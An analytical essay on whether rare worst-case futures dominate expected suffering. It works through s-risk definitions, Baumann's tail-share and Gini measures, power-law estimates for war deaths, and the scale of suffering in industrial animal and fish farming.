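# Whether rare worst-case outcomes dominate the expected suffering of the future

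## The question and how to measure it

Expected suffering is the sum, over all possible futures, of the amount of suffering in each one multiplied by that future's probability. Researchers who want to reduce suffering over the long run use this figure to decide which dangers deserve attention first, but they disagree about which futures contribute most to it. Some think most of it comes from a few improbable futures with suffering on an enormous scale, while others think it comes from much likelier futures with a moderate amount.

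In one imagined future, the world carries on roughly as it is, with factory farms, disease and war. This future has a probability of 50 percent, and its suffering counts as 1 unit. In another, with a probability of one in a thousand, a civilization spreads far beyond Earth and creates huge numbers of minds that suffer, for a total of 10,000 units. If all other futures contain no suffering, the first contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units to expected suffering, and the second contributes 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units, twenty times as much.

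That result depends on the assumed probability of one in a thousand. The break-even probability, at which a rare, large harm contributes as much expected suffering as a likely, smaller one, is one in 20,000 in this example. At one in a million, the vast future adds 0.01 units, a fiftieth of what the ordinary future adds. Researchers can't determine from past events whether something that has never happened has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million, so they have to estimate it indirectly.

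### What counts as a suffering risk

Writers on the subject would call the vast future in the example a suffering risk, or s-risk, meaning a possible event that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. They disagree about how much suffering that requires, and the disagreement bears directly on this report's question.

An older definition sets an absolute threshold. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* gives the version Max Daniel used in 2017, in which an s-risk would cause an astronomical amount of suffering, far more than Earth has seen in its whole history. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* has a similar requirement. It treats a permanent global dictatorship as a dystopia, but as an s-risk only if the suffering is astronomical in extent, for instance because it spreads to other planets.

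A large enough civilization easily exceeds an absolute threshold for s-risks. If a society fills many galaxies and almost everyone in it lives well, occasional headaches could still add up to more suffering than Earth has ever seen. Calling that an s-risk suggests to many readers that somebody ought to prevent the whole future.

A relative threshold avoids this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016, last revised 2019) defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means significant relative to the "action-relevant" part of expected future suffering. The Center adds this qualifier because there may be far more suffering that nobody can influence. An s-risk on this definition need not make the future bad on balance. The Center's example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings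 in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones, a ratio of one to ten billion.

The relative definition excludes the headaches, but it builds part of the answer into the term "s-risk". In the example of the two futures, expected suffering is 10.5 units. The vast future is clearly significant relative to that total, while the ordinary future, at 1 unit, contains less than a tenth of it and hardly seems significant. If the probability of the vast future falls to one in a million, expected suffering falls to 0.51 units. The ordinary future still contains 1 unit, but that is now about twice the expected amount, so it arguably counts as an s-risk too. Because the threshold moves with the total, the claim that "most expected suffering comes from s-risks" is close to true by definition. Finding out whether the worst futures dominate requires a fixed threshold or, better, a measure that doesn't use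 the term.

### Baumann's hypothesis

Tobias Baumann, who writes on future suffering for the Center for Reducing Suffering, proposed a way to measure this in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*. The essay had appeared by October 2020, when *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (Baumann 2020) referred to it. Baumann treats the question as one about the shape of a probability distribution.

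Let Ω be the set of possible futures, P their probabilities, and S(ω) the amount of suffering in a particular future ω. Expected suffering is the integral

E(S) = ∫ S(ω) dP(ω), taken over all of Ω,

which is the sum from the example, extended to any number of futures. Next, rank the futures by how much suffering they contain and cut off the worst fraction α. Baumann writes Sα for the part of the integral that those futures supply, so that S₁ is the whole of expected suffering. The ratio Sα/S₁ is the tail share. With α at 0.01, it is the fraction of expected suffering that comes from the worst 1 percent of outcomes.

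Baumann calls the claim that this ratio is large the "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis"; a shorter name is tail dominance. The claim needs a threshold before it can be true or false. He offers two, while admitting that any choice is arbitrary: more than 50 percent of suffering comes from the worst 1 percent of outcomes, or more than 80 percent from the worst 5 percent.

The two-future example meets both thresholds. The worst 1 percent of outcomes includes all of the vast future, which has a probability of 0.1 percent, and part of the ordinary one, and it holds about 95 percent of the total suffering. If the vast future has the break-even probability of one in 20,000, the worst 1 percent hold 51 percent, which just passes, but the worst 5 percent hold only 55 percent, well short of the required 80. At a probability of one in a million, the worst 1 percent hold 4 percent. So the two thresholds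 are not interchangeable, and a change in one poorly known probability can move the result from one extreme to the other.

Baumann also suggests the Gini coefficient, the figure economists use for inequality of income:

G = (2/S₁) ∫ Sα dα − 1, with α running from 0 to 1.

G is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and approaches 1 as all the suffering becomes concentrated in a vanishingly small fraction of futures. One proposal is to read the hypothesis as "G is at least 0.75". For comparison, the estimate for global income is 0.61 to 0.68.

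The tail share is a better measure of this claim than the Gini coefficient, which needs no choice of α but is a poor guide to the far tail. If four futures in five contain no suffering and the rest all contain the same amount, the Gini coefficient is 0.8, well above Baumann's threshold, but the worst 1 percent of outcomes hold just 5 percent of expected suffering. The bad outcome in this example has a one-in-five chance, so it is not a rare catastrophe.

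### Three shapes a distribution can take

The tail share depends on how quickly probability falls as outcomes get worse. Three families of distribution cover most cases.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, arises when many independent influences add together. If ten coins are tossed and each scores 3 for heads and 1 for tails, the total lies between 10 and 30 and averages 20. The worst 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences (those with at least nine heads) account for about 1 percent of outcomes and 1.5 percent of the expected total, so the tail of a quantity like this is not worth planning around. Baumann adds that a normal variable can be negative, which makes it an awkward model for an amount of suffering.

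If we multiply the ten scores together, the coins and probabilities stay the same, but the product runs from 1 to 59,049. A typical run, with five heads, gives 243, while the average is 1,024. The same 11 sequences now account for 24 percent of the expected total. The product roughly follows a lognormal distribution, which results from multiplying many independent factors. Its spread is sigma (σ), the standard deviation of the quantity's logarithm. At σ = 1, the worst 1 percent of outcomes account for about 9 percent of the total, and at σ = 2 they account for 37 percent.

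In a Pareto distribution, or power law, probability falls at a fixed rate as severity rises, and the tail index measures that rate. With a tail index of 2, the chance of exceeding a level ten times as high is a hundred times smaller, so the greater severity does not nearly make up for the lower probability. With a tail index of 1.1, the chance is only about thirteen times smaller. Each tenfold step up in severity then contributes nearly as much to the average as the step before it, and the worst 1 percent of outcomes account for 66 percent of expected suffering. At an index of 1 or below, the average is infinite and the tail's share of it is undefined.

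Lognormal and Pareto distributions are both heavy-tailed (sometimes called "fat-tailed"), meaning their extreme values are rare, but not rare enough to ignore when averaging. Heavy-tailed distributions vary widely, as the shares below show. Baumann gives formulas for most of the Gini coefficients; the other columns follow from the standard formulas for each distribution.

| Distribution | Worst 1% hold | Worst 5% hold | Gini |
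|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (average 100, standard deviation 20) | 1.5% | 7% | 0.11 |
| Exponential | 6% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 26% | 0.52 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 64% | 0.84 |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | 10% | 22% | 0.33 |
| Pareto, tail index 1.1 | 66% | 76% | 0.83 |

The lognormal with σ = 2 and the Pareto with index 1.1 have almost the same Gini coefficient, but the worst 1 percent of futures account for 37 percent of total suffering under the lognormal and 66 percent under the Pareto. Neither meets the stricter test of 80 percent from the worst 5 percent. The worst 1 percent account for at least half of the total if a lognormal has a σ of at least about 2.3 or a Pareto has a tail index of at most about 1.18. Showing that future suffering is heavy-tailed therefore does not establish that the worst 1 percent of futures account for most of it.

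Baumann, who thinks a lognormal model plausible for future suffering, uses these families of distributions to form a starting expectation before looking at the future in particular. He judges that distributions concentrated enough to support his hypothesis are "not particularly common, but also not unheard of". He also concludes that common sense moderately supports a focus on worst cases. Researchers often model the damage from natural disasters with heavy-tailed distributions, and it seems right to prepare mostly for severe disasters, but almost nobody prepares for an earthquake that would kill half the population. Police forces spend a significant fraction of their resources, but far from all, on the worst crimes.

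This is weak evidence, because people's preparations reflect what they can imagine or afford. If societies systematically neglect very rare disasters, that neglect doesn't show that the disasters matter little.

### Outcomes, world states and sources

A tail share is always a share of some particular distribution, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The most literal reading of the question is about outcomes, meaning how much suffering there turns out to be once everything has happened. Baumann doubts that this is the useful reading. Nobody knows how large the universe or multiverse is, or whether our world is a simulation, and this uncertainty alone can make the distribution of outcomes extremely unequal.

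Suppose a future society is equally likely to be cooperative or hostile, and a hostile one would produce three times as much suffering per inhabitant. Suppose also that, because of an unsettled question in physics, there is a 1 percent chance that the population will be a million times larger than otherwise. The worst 1 percent of outcomes are then the ones with the larger population, and they account for 99.99 percent of expected suffering. But this tail dominance doesn't help anyone decide what to do, because no one can change the physics and a hostile society is three times as bad as a cooperative one at either population size.

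So Baumann prefers to ask about world states. A world state describes society at a chosen point: which values have power, how far the main actors cooperate, and how advanced their technology is. He assumes that civilization eventually settles into a steady state and uses that as the point, though he also mentions a pivotal moment such as the arrival of transformative AI, or a date one or two centuries away. He then considers how much suffering to expect from each world state, given the remaining uncertainty. In the example, the hostile society has three times the expected suffering of the cooperative one, whatever the physics, and the worst 1 percent of world states account for 1.5 percent of all expected suffering.

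Averaging over unresolved questions in this way can lower the tail share or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it, so the choice between outcomes and world states partly settles the dispute in advance. Baumann thinks it more likely that extreme cases dominate the distribution of outcomes, but his moderate conclusion is about world states. He is not sure that expected suffering varies across world states by more than a factor of a million, and he treats this as a reason for restraint, though a weak one. If the worst kind of state is a million times as bad as an ordinary state that is nearly certain to arise, it adds as much expected suffering as the ordinary state at a probability of one in a million. The worst states could therefore easily dominate even within that range, depending on how fast probabilities fall as states get worse.

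A separate question is how the suffering within a single future divides among its causes. If a future were certain to happen and one industry caused nine-tenths of its suffering, the sources would be highly concentrated but there would be no tail of outcomes. Conversely, a tail outcome can have many possible sources. If fifty independent routes to catastrophe each had a probability of one in a thousand, the chance of catastrophe would be about 5 percent, and each route would account for only a small part of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that s-risks in general are like this, since each specific scenario may be improbable while the chance that at least one occurs is fairly high. The Center for Reducing Suffering concludes that avoiding an s-risk means avoiding every route to it.

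Baumann thinks concentration among sources and concentration among scenarios probably go together, because today's sources of suffering were possible future scenarios for people in the past. That may be so, but the two are only loosely related, and an estimate of one cannot be used as an estimate of the other.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Baumann's colleague Magnus Vinding shows that even steep concentration can involve far more than "a few" causes. In the United States in 2007, the richest 1 percent held 35 percent of all wealth and the next 4 percent held 27 percent, which fails both of Baumann's thresholds. Word frequencies are more concentrated. In the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English texts, 135 words, or 0.27 percent of the vocabulary, account for half of all word occurrences. This easily meets Baumann's first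 threshold, but someone trying to prevent 135 different sources of suffering would still have a broad task.

### What depends on the answer

Whether worst cases dominate affects where to put effort. If they do, Baumann argues, it is worth thinking about specific scenarios and how to prevent them. If they do not, it is better to favor strategies that do some good in many or all futures. It also affects how far to act on a possibility merely because its stakes are high, which Baumann (2020) calls a wager in *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering*. The larger the share of suffering that comes from worst cases, the more weight such wagers deserve.

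In a simple model, Baumann compares a future without severe suffering, a future with about as much as now, and a future with suffering on an astronomical scale. His "worst-case focus" is the claim that preventing the astronomical outcome matters most, because the increase from the present level to the astronomical one is so much larger than the increase from none to the present level that it outweighs the lower probability. Someone who rejects this claim completely would instead try to make a future without severe suffering more likely.

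Even with tail dominance, the best target depends on how much suffering a given effort removes. In the opening example, cutting the probability of the vast future by a tenth removes 1 unit of expected suffering, and the same cut for the ordinary future removes 0.05. But if people can lower the probability of the vast future by only a thousandth, that removes 0.01 units, and work on the ordinary future removes five times as much. Baumann grants that very bad futures may be bad partly because suffering in them is hard to prevent. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the case for worst-case work requires that a fairly small set of factors account for a large fraction of expected suffering and that people alive now have some power over those factors.

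Vinding argues that a broad strategy can reduce expected suffering more than a targeted one even when the tail is very heavy. Suppose the worst 3 percent of scenarios hold half of all expected suffering. A targeted effort that removes 1 percent of the suffering in those scenarios reduces the total by 0.5 percent. A broader effort, such as persuading more people to care about the problem, does better if it removes just over 0.5 percent of the suffering across all scenarios. Vinding claims only that some real efforts may have that breadth, which is an empirical question.

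Researchers could also focus on the wrong disasters. Even if a handful of scenarios hold most expected suffering, nobody has a reliable list of them. Vinding compares a narrow focus to drawing one ticket out of a hundred in the hope of getting the longest. If the choice rests mostly on speculation, the odds of drawing the right ticket are poor, and the worst sources of future suffering could be ones that researchers now give little weight or that nobody has thought of.

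## Wars, where the tail has been measured

Historians have counted the dead of several hundred wars, and statisticians have used those counts to measure how heavy the tail of the distribution is. There are no such counts for future suffering. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* uses war as its main example of a heavy tail, and Baumann finds it plausible, but not obvious, that people should concentrate on preventing the worst wars.

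Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, count 40.2 million deaths in the 662 wars that the Correlates of War project, a standard academic database, lists for 1816 to 2007. World War II accounts for 16.6 million, or 41 percent. The number of wars is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Bartlett (2026) reports in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded more conflicts in 2025 than in any earlier year of its series, and that about 244,600 people died in them. World War II killed about eleven times that many soldiers in an average year.

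### The tail share of a power law

In a Pareto distribution the tail share depends only on the tail index. Call the index a and the smallest possible severity m. The chance that an outcome exceeds x is (m/x)^a, so the worst fraction q of outcomes begins at a severity of m × q^(−1/a). If a is above 1, the average of all outcomes beyond any given level is a/(a − 1) times that level. The worst fraction q therefore contributes q × m × q^(−1/a) × a/(a − 1) to the overall average, which is m × a/(a − 1). Dividing one by the other leaves

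tail share = q^(1 − 1/a).

At an index of 1.5, the worst 1 percent of outcomes account for 0.01^(1/3), or about 21 percent, of the total. They account for half at an index of about 1.18. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti cite an estimate of 1.4 to 1.5 for terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2005, which means that the deadliest 1 percent of attacks caused roughly 21 to 27 percent of the deaths.

(Papers on war rarely give the tail index itself. Some give the exponent of the probability density, which is the index plus 1, and others a "shape parameter", which is 1 divided by the index. All the figures below are tail indices.)

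For whole wars, almost every published estimate of the index is below 1. An uncapped power law with an index that low has no finite average, so the formula fails. At an index of 0.53, it gives the worst 1 percent of wars 59 times the total. So any statement about the average war needs an upper limit on how bad a war can be.

### Two thousand years of conflict

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths each, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. They counted civilians as well as soldiers, and included the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. They also rescaled each death toll to the world population of 2015, which raises their count for World War II from 73 million deaths to 228 million. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period in the third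 century killed about 19 percent of the world's population, equivalent to 1.35 billion deaths in 2015.

The estimated tail index is 0.63 for conflicts above 145,000 rescaled deaths, and 0.67 for the 331 conflicts above 25,000 deaths in the original, unscaled counts. Either figure implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than are alive.

Their solution is to build the limit into the calculation. They set a cap H of 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015, and replace each death toll y with a stretched value

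z = L − H × log((H − y)/(H − L)),

where L is the lower threshold. A war that kills 1 percent of humanity hardly moves, to 1.005 percent. A war that kills 99 percent moves to 4.6 times the world population, and one that kills everybody moves to infinity. The stretched values have no upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb can fit an ordinary power law to them and then convert the result back into deaths.

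The corrected average, called the "shadow mean", is 36.9 million deaths per conflict above the threshold, about 2.1 times the observed average of 17.7 million. With other thresholds the ratio ranges from 1.85 to 2.9. The observed average is too low because a sample of a few hundred wars usually lacks some of the rarest and largest ones, which account for much of the true average.

Cirillo and Taleb do not report a tail share, but their fitted curve implies that the worst 1 percent of these large conflicts, those with more than about 460 million rescaled deaths, account for roughly three-quarters of all expected deaths. The worst 5 percent account for about nine-tenths. On this estimate, war passes both of Baumann's tests for tail dominance.

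Old death tolls are unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb checked how much that matters by randomly deleting up to a tenth of the large conflicts, 100,000 times. The index stayed below 1 in more than 99 percent of runs, and went above 1 only when the deletions removed most of the very largest wars. Outsiders could not repeat the exercise, at least for some time. Spagat (2017) complained in *Pinker versus Taleb* that the two had refused to share their data.

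### Interstate wars since 1823

A shorter, better-documented record gives a similar result. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and counts only battle deaths. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, with a tail index of 0.53 ± 0.07. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti estimate 0.54 to 0.64 from three databases that include civil wars, and cite an older estimate of about 0.4 from the Correlates of War data. The estimates differ by more than their stated errors, but all are well below 1.

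In the newest work, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025; final version in *Science Advances*, August 2026), Clauset, Walter and colleagues study what produces such a tail. They keep the estimate of 0.53 and add yearly death counts for 1946 to 2008. They find that wars become large mainly by escalating, rather than by starting with intense fighting or lasting a long time. In each further year of a war, the yearly death toll has about a 10 percent chance of at least doubling and a 1 percent chance of growing tenfold or more. Decreases of the same proportions are about as likely.

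Civil wars that kill more than about 500 people a year have a slight tendency to de-escalate, which in simulations is enough to explain why so few become enormous. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a single country's population and rebel groups' scarce resources limit the fighting. They find no such tendency in interstate wars, which are as likely to grow as to shrink whatever their size. The evidence for this is thin, because yearly data exist for only 22 interstate wars and the interstate simulations use escalation rates from civil wars.

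### How much the cap matters

Suppose every event causes at least 1 unit of harm, and harm follows a power law up to some maximum. Events that would have exceeded the maximum cause exactly that much harm.

| Maximum harm | Average, index 0.5 | Worst 1% hold | Average, index 1.5 | Worst 1% hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 199 | 50% | 2.98 | 21.0% |
| 100,000 | 631 | 84% | 2.99 | 21.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999 | 95% | 3.00 | 21.5% |
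| 10,000,000 | 6,324 | 98% | 3.00 | 21.5% |

At a tail index of 1.5, the cap makes almost no difference. At 0.5, the average grows with the cap raised to the power of 1 minus the index, so each tenfold increase in the cap roughly triples the average. It also raises the tail share. Two people who agree on the tail index but assume different caps can therefore disagree about whether the worst 1 percent of wars account for half of the harm or nearly all of it.

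For wars, uncertainty about the cap is a minor problem, because the cap is the world's population, which is known to well within a factor of ten. When Cirillo and Taleb raise it from 7.2 to 9 billion, the corrected average rises by 9 percent, from 36.9 to 40.4 million.

Suffering presumably has a maximum too, since a civilization can control only so much matter and energy, and each suffering mind needs some of both. So the average would be finite whatever the index. But estimates of that maximum can easily differ by a factor of ten billion, depending on how far a civilization spreads and how many minds it could run, and data about smaller harms can't settle which estimate is right. At an index of 0.5, that difference alone changes expected suffering by a factor of 100,000.

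### Evidence that the tail thins

A power law that fits well up to a certain size may not continue beyond it. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) looked at the share of the world's population killed in conflict each year from 1400 to 2000. Years in which conflict killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity make up 22 percent of the period and account for 76 percent of the deaths. This resembles tail dominance, but above about 0.1 percent the number of years falls off much faster than a power law would predict. In the worst year, conflict killed just under 1 percent of humanity.

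In Grilo's data, war killed an average of 0.09 percent of the population a year, so even if the six worst years had all been as deadly as the worst one, the top 1 percent of years would account for at most 11 percent of the deaths. The top 5 percent account for between a third and 55 percent. Both shares fail Baumann's tests, while the wars in Cirillo and Taleb's data pass them easily.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of unit. The Thirty Years' War is one event in a list of wars but 31 entries in a list of years, so counting by years breaks up the events that make the tail heavy. A commenter on Grilo's earlier post *Can a war cause human extinction?* made a similar objection and suspected that the estimates were biased downward. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) documents the same effect at a smaller scale, finding that individual attacks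 within a war follow a power law with an index of about 1.5, while whole wars have an index between 0.5 and 0.7. For questions about the future, the total over a whole disaster seems the better unit, because expected suffering is a sum over entire futures and a catastrophe is worse the longer it lasts.

Grilo's correction for missing records is also shaky. Peter Brecke, who compiled the underlying catalog, guessed that it captures 3 to 5 percent of conflict deaths in 1400 and nearly all of them by 2000, and called this "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Grilo scales up each year's deaths accordingly, which multiplies the deaths of the Thirty Years' War by about twelve, though historians are much more likely to have missed small wars than that one. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

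The bend in the curve may still be real. Grilo attributes it to the limit set by the world's population, but that can't fully explain a bend that begins a thousand times below the limit. A limit on how many people armies can kill in a year seems a more likely cause. That limit would depend on their weapons, and the data, which end in 2000, include no large nuclear war.

### Extrapolating from a few large wars

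The disagreement over the bend matters because the estimate of expected deaths depends mostly on wars larger than any in the data. If we extend Clauset's curve to a cap of 8 billion deaths and treat every war that would pass the cap as killing everybody, about 47 percent of expected deaths come from wars that leave no survivors, and 97 percent come from wars larger than World War II. If the curve bends downward soon after the largest war on record, nearly all the expected deaths from these larger wars disappear. Fifty-one wars are too few to determine which curve is right, and with a sample of that size a lognormal distribution fits about as well as a power law.

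Published estimates of the chance of extinction from war vary widely. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose figures appear in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, fitted a power law in which one war in 200 is at least twice as large as World War II and three in 10,000 kill at least 8 billion people. Those odds correspond to a tail index of about 0.51. Grilo fitted about 100 types of distribution to the worst tenth of years and got annual extinction probabilities ranging from zero to about 5 percent. The upper figure can't be right, because at that rate humanity would almost certainly have died out during the six centuries the data cover.

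Even with power laws alone, the estimate depends heavily on where the fit starts. A fit to the worst half of the years gives an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 8,000, while a fit to the worst 32 years gives about 1 in 100 billion. Grilo prefers the second because points far out in the tail are more relevant to extinction. That is reasonable, but a power law fitted to 32 points, most of them from a handful of wars, is weak support for a probability that small. The commenter on the earlier post distrusted such figures because anyone who starts from one in many trillions would need absurdly strong evidence to become worried at all.

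Extrapolation also depends on the future resembling the past. Clauset's model, which keeps the risk of war constant, gives a 43 percent chance of a war at least as deadly as World War II in any hundred years. The relative peace since 1945 doesn't contradict this, because it would have to last about another century before it became statistically distinguishable from luck.

Other researchers do find changes. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) detects shifts around 1910 and 1950, and *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds that wars after World War II were less deadly relative to population, though not in absolute numbers. Spagat notes that a test over the whole record can easily miss a recent change. For example, if 500 tosses of a fair coin are followed by 50 tosses of a biased one that give 35 heads, a test of all 550 tosses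 will not detect the bias.

This dispute matters less for the tail share than it seems to. If wars became half as common but the distribution of their sizes stayed the same, expected deaths would halve, and the worst 1 percent of wars would still account for the same share of them. Only a change in the shape of the distribution would change that share, and the evidence about shape comes from the largest wars, and there are few of those.

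### From wars to the far future

Tail dominance is worth taking seriously because war deaths have had a tail index well below 1 across wars that killed from about seven thousand to seventeen million people. Clauset and colleagues offer a plausible reason, which is that wars grow by repeated multiplication with nothing to slow them down. It is therefore worth asking whether anything would slow a proposed future catastrophe as it grew, as a country's limited population seems to do in civil wars.

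The tail index for wars does not carry over to the suffering of the far future. It describes deaths, and death tolls leave out animals and how long and how intensely people suffered. It also describes many separate events affecting one species on one planet, while the far future will happen only once. Using 0.53 in a model of galactic civilizations means extrapolating from a little more than three orders of magnitude to perhaps thirty.

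War deaths are also outcomes, and Baumann cares more about world states, which people could identify in advance. The war data are evidence against the tail dominating across world states. Clauset and colleagues simulated civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, and most of the simulated death tolls for each country fell between 1,000 and a million. Large wars mostly begin like small ones. If nobody can tell at the outset which war will become the next world war, then all wars of a given type have about the same expected death toll when they start, and the tail share across those starting points is small even though the tail share across outcomes is huge. Someone who wants to prevent the worst war would then have little choice but to work on preventing wars in general or stopping them from escalating.

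## Animal farming and suffering as a by-product

The suffering in industrial animal farming is by-product suffering (also called incidental suffering), which agents cause while pursuing some other goal. Farmers and food companies wanted cheap meat, eggs and fish, and the methods that made these foods cheap also made animals suffer. Because farming harms animals every day in almost every country, it is a good test of whether likely, ordinary causes of suffering can rival rare catastrophes such as world wars.

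### How many animals

According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals in 2024. The Center on Long-Term Risk puts the 1970 figure at at least 10 billion. The total has grown up to ninefold since then, while the human population has slightly more than doubled. Most of the animals killed were chickens, and ducks, at 4.2 billion, outnumbered pigs, sheep and cows combined. As Javanaud and Poore (2026) point out in *Defining a Farmed Animal*, the count omits about 7 billion male chicks that hatcheries kill each year soon after hatching because they will never lay eggs.

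Governments report fish by weight, so researchers estimate the number by dividing tonnage by a typical weight for each species. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, found that the number of farmed fish killed rose ninefold between 1990 and 2019. The Fishcount project's latest estimates, for 2022, are 133 billion farmed fish (86 to 181 billion) and 630 billion farmed crustaceans (310 to 950 billion). Fish farms now supply more than half of the fish people eat, according to UN News' *Global fish production hits new high, but climate threats loom* (2026).

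Mood, Lara and colleagues measure an animal welfare problem by multiplying the number of animals by the duration and severity of what they go through. A count of deaths gives only the number of animals. In *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, McKay and Shah (2025) also estimate how many animals are alive on farms at any moment, which reflects how long they live.

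| Group (year of estimate) | Killed per year | Alive at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens raised for meat (2023) | 76 billion | 10 billion |
| Farmed fish (2022) | 134 billion | 223 billion |
| Farmed shrimp (2020) | 440 billion | 230 billion |
| Black soldier fly larvae and mealworms (2022) | 472 billion | 38 billion |

The insect figure is very uncertain, ranging from 51 billion to 2.6 trillion killed. It also leaves out crickets. Farms sold or killed another 370 to 430 billion of them in 2020, according to *Chains of Commerce*, a review of the wildlife trade.

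The ranking depends on how much a year of a farmed fish's life counts compared with a year of a chicken's. Farmed fish account for more suffering than chickens unless a fish-year counts for less than about a twenty-second of a chicken-year. (A commenter on the online version of McKay and Shah's report thinks there are 18.8 billion chickens rather than 10 billion, which would move the threshold to about a twelfth.) Nobody knows the right weight, and the measures researchers have proposed, such as brain mass, the number of neurons or the probability that a species is conscious, give very different answers.

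### How cheap food produces suffering

Farmers favor chickens because they turn feed into meat efficiently, breed quickly and need little land, as *From pork to poultry* explains. The average person ate 2.86 kilograms of chicken in 1961 and 16.96 kilograms in 2022, according to Sentient Media. A chicken provides far less meat than a cow, so producing the same amount of meat now takes many more animals. The crowded sheds that keep the price low also make the chickens' lives bad.

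Farmed animals cannot resist, bargain or sue, so they have only the protection people choose to give them. Javanaud and Poore show that the European Union's general directive on farm animals excludes all invertebrates, and that the main federal slaughter law in the United States excludes poultry and fish. Mood and colleagues found that between 70 and 72 percent of farmed fish have no legal protection at slaughter, and that most die by suffocating in air or icy water without first being made unconscious.

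People can cause this suffering without hating animals or thinking that they feel nothing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that people developed factory farming technology to satisfy a taste for meat. In a 2018 survey that Open Philanthropy cites, between 62 and 79 percent of respondents in the United States, Brazil, India and Russia agreed that animals used for food feel pain about as much as humans do. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* reports that most people find common farming practices unacceptable, even in places where people eat a lot of meat. The harm can continue as long as people care more about the price of food or expect somebody else to deal with it.

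People can eat only so much, which limits the growth of animal farming. The growth rate of land animal slaughter has been falling, though at 1.85 percent in 2024 it was still more than twice that of the human population. But the number of animals killed can keep growing if producers farm smaller ones, since a ton of larvae contains far more individuals than a ton of beef. McKay and Shah forecast that farms will kill about 5.9 trillion chickens, fish, shrimp and insects in 2033, up from 1.6 trillion in 2023, and that 95 percent will be invertebrates. Most of the increase comes from insect farming. Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming* reports that companies that received 37 percent of the investment have failed or are in trouble, but its median projection is still 3.9 trillion larvae killed in 2030.

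### An improbable disaster or a likely one

In 1900, most farms were small and antibiotics did not exist, so someone trying to foresee the worst suffering of the coming century would probably have missed factory farming. A prediction that people would one day kill 88 billion land animals a year, most of them from factory farms, would have seemed extreme. Since it came true, one lesson is that forecasters should take far-fetched bad futures more seriously.

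Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is, because we are looking at one scenario that happened out of a long list of equally strange ones that did not. A forecaster who had worried about all of them would have worried mostly about things that never occurred.

The scenario also looks much less far-fetched when described in general terms. In 1900 people already raised animals for food, ate more meat as they got richer, and knew from the history of slavery what owners will do to those who cannot resist. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses slavery as its example of the same mechanism: apart from deliberate punishments, slaveholders mostly caused suffering as a side effect of getting cheap labor, and other people allowed it because they gave the victims little moral weight. In 1900 there was perhaps an even chance that some new technology would make it profitable to treat powerless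 beings this way on a much larger scale.

The two descriptions give very different tail shares. Suppose half of the futures possible in 1900 contained the same amount of this harm and the rest contained no suffering. The worst 1 percent of futures would then account for 2 percent of the expected suffering. If only one future in a hundred contained the harm, the worst 1 percent would account for all of it. The general description seems better for planning. A reformer in 1900 who expected only that someone would find cheaper ways to exploit animals could have pressed for cruelty laws that covered farms, without foreseeing the modern chicken shed. Most countries now have cruelty laws, but they typically exempt farm animals.

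It is unclear whether factory farming is the largest source of suffering that humans cause today. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann doubts that it is, citing industrial fishing, insect farming and the animals that people harm incidentally. He takes the concentration of suffering among present sources as a hint about how concentrated it may be among future scenarios.

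His point about fishing is strong if we count deaths, but weaker if we count time spent suffering. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish caught a year from 2000 to 2019, at least twelve times the number of land animals that slaughterhouses kill now. If a caught fish takes an hour to die, these deaths add up to 125 to 250 million fish-years of suffering a year, compared with 10 billion chicken-years on farms. For the totals to match, that hour would have to be 40 to 80 times as bad as an average hour of a chicken's life, which is a lot to require but may be true of suffocation.

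Incidental harm is harder to dismiss. Rowe estimates that people directly kill or use between 100 trillion and 10 quadrillion invertebrates a year, mostly by spraying pesticides on crops. If each suffers for an hour, that is between 11 billion and 1.1 trillion animal-years of suffering. Whether pesticides cause more suffering than farms therefore depends almost entirely on how much an insect can suffer.

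The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the number of wild vertebrates at about 10,000 times the number of humans, while farmed land animals outnumber humans by only three or four to one. The claim seems to require assuming either that wild animals suffer little or that farmed animals suffer a great deal.

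### By-product suffering in a larger civilization

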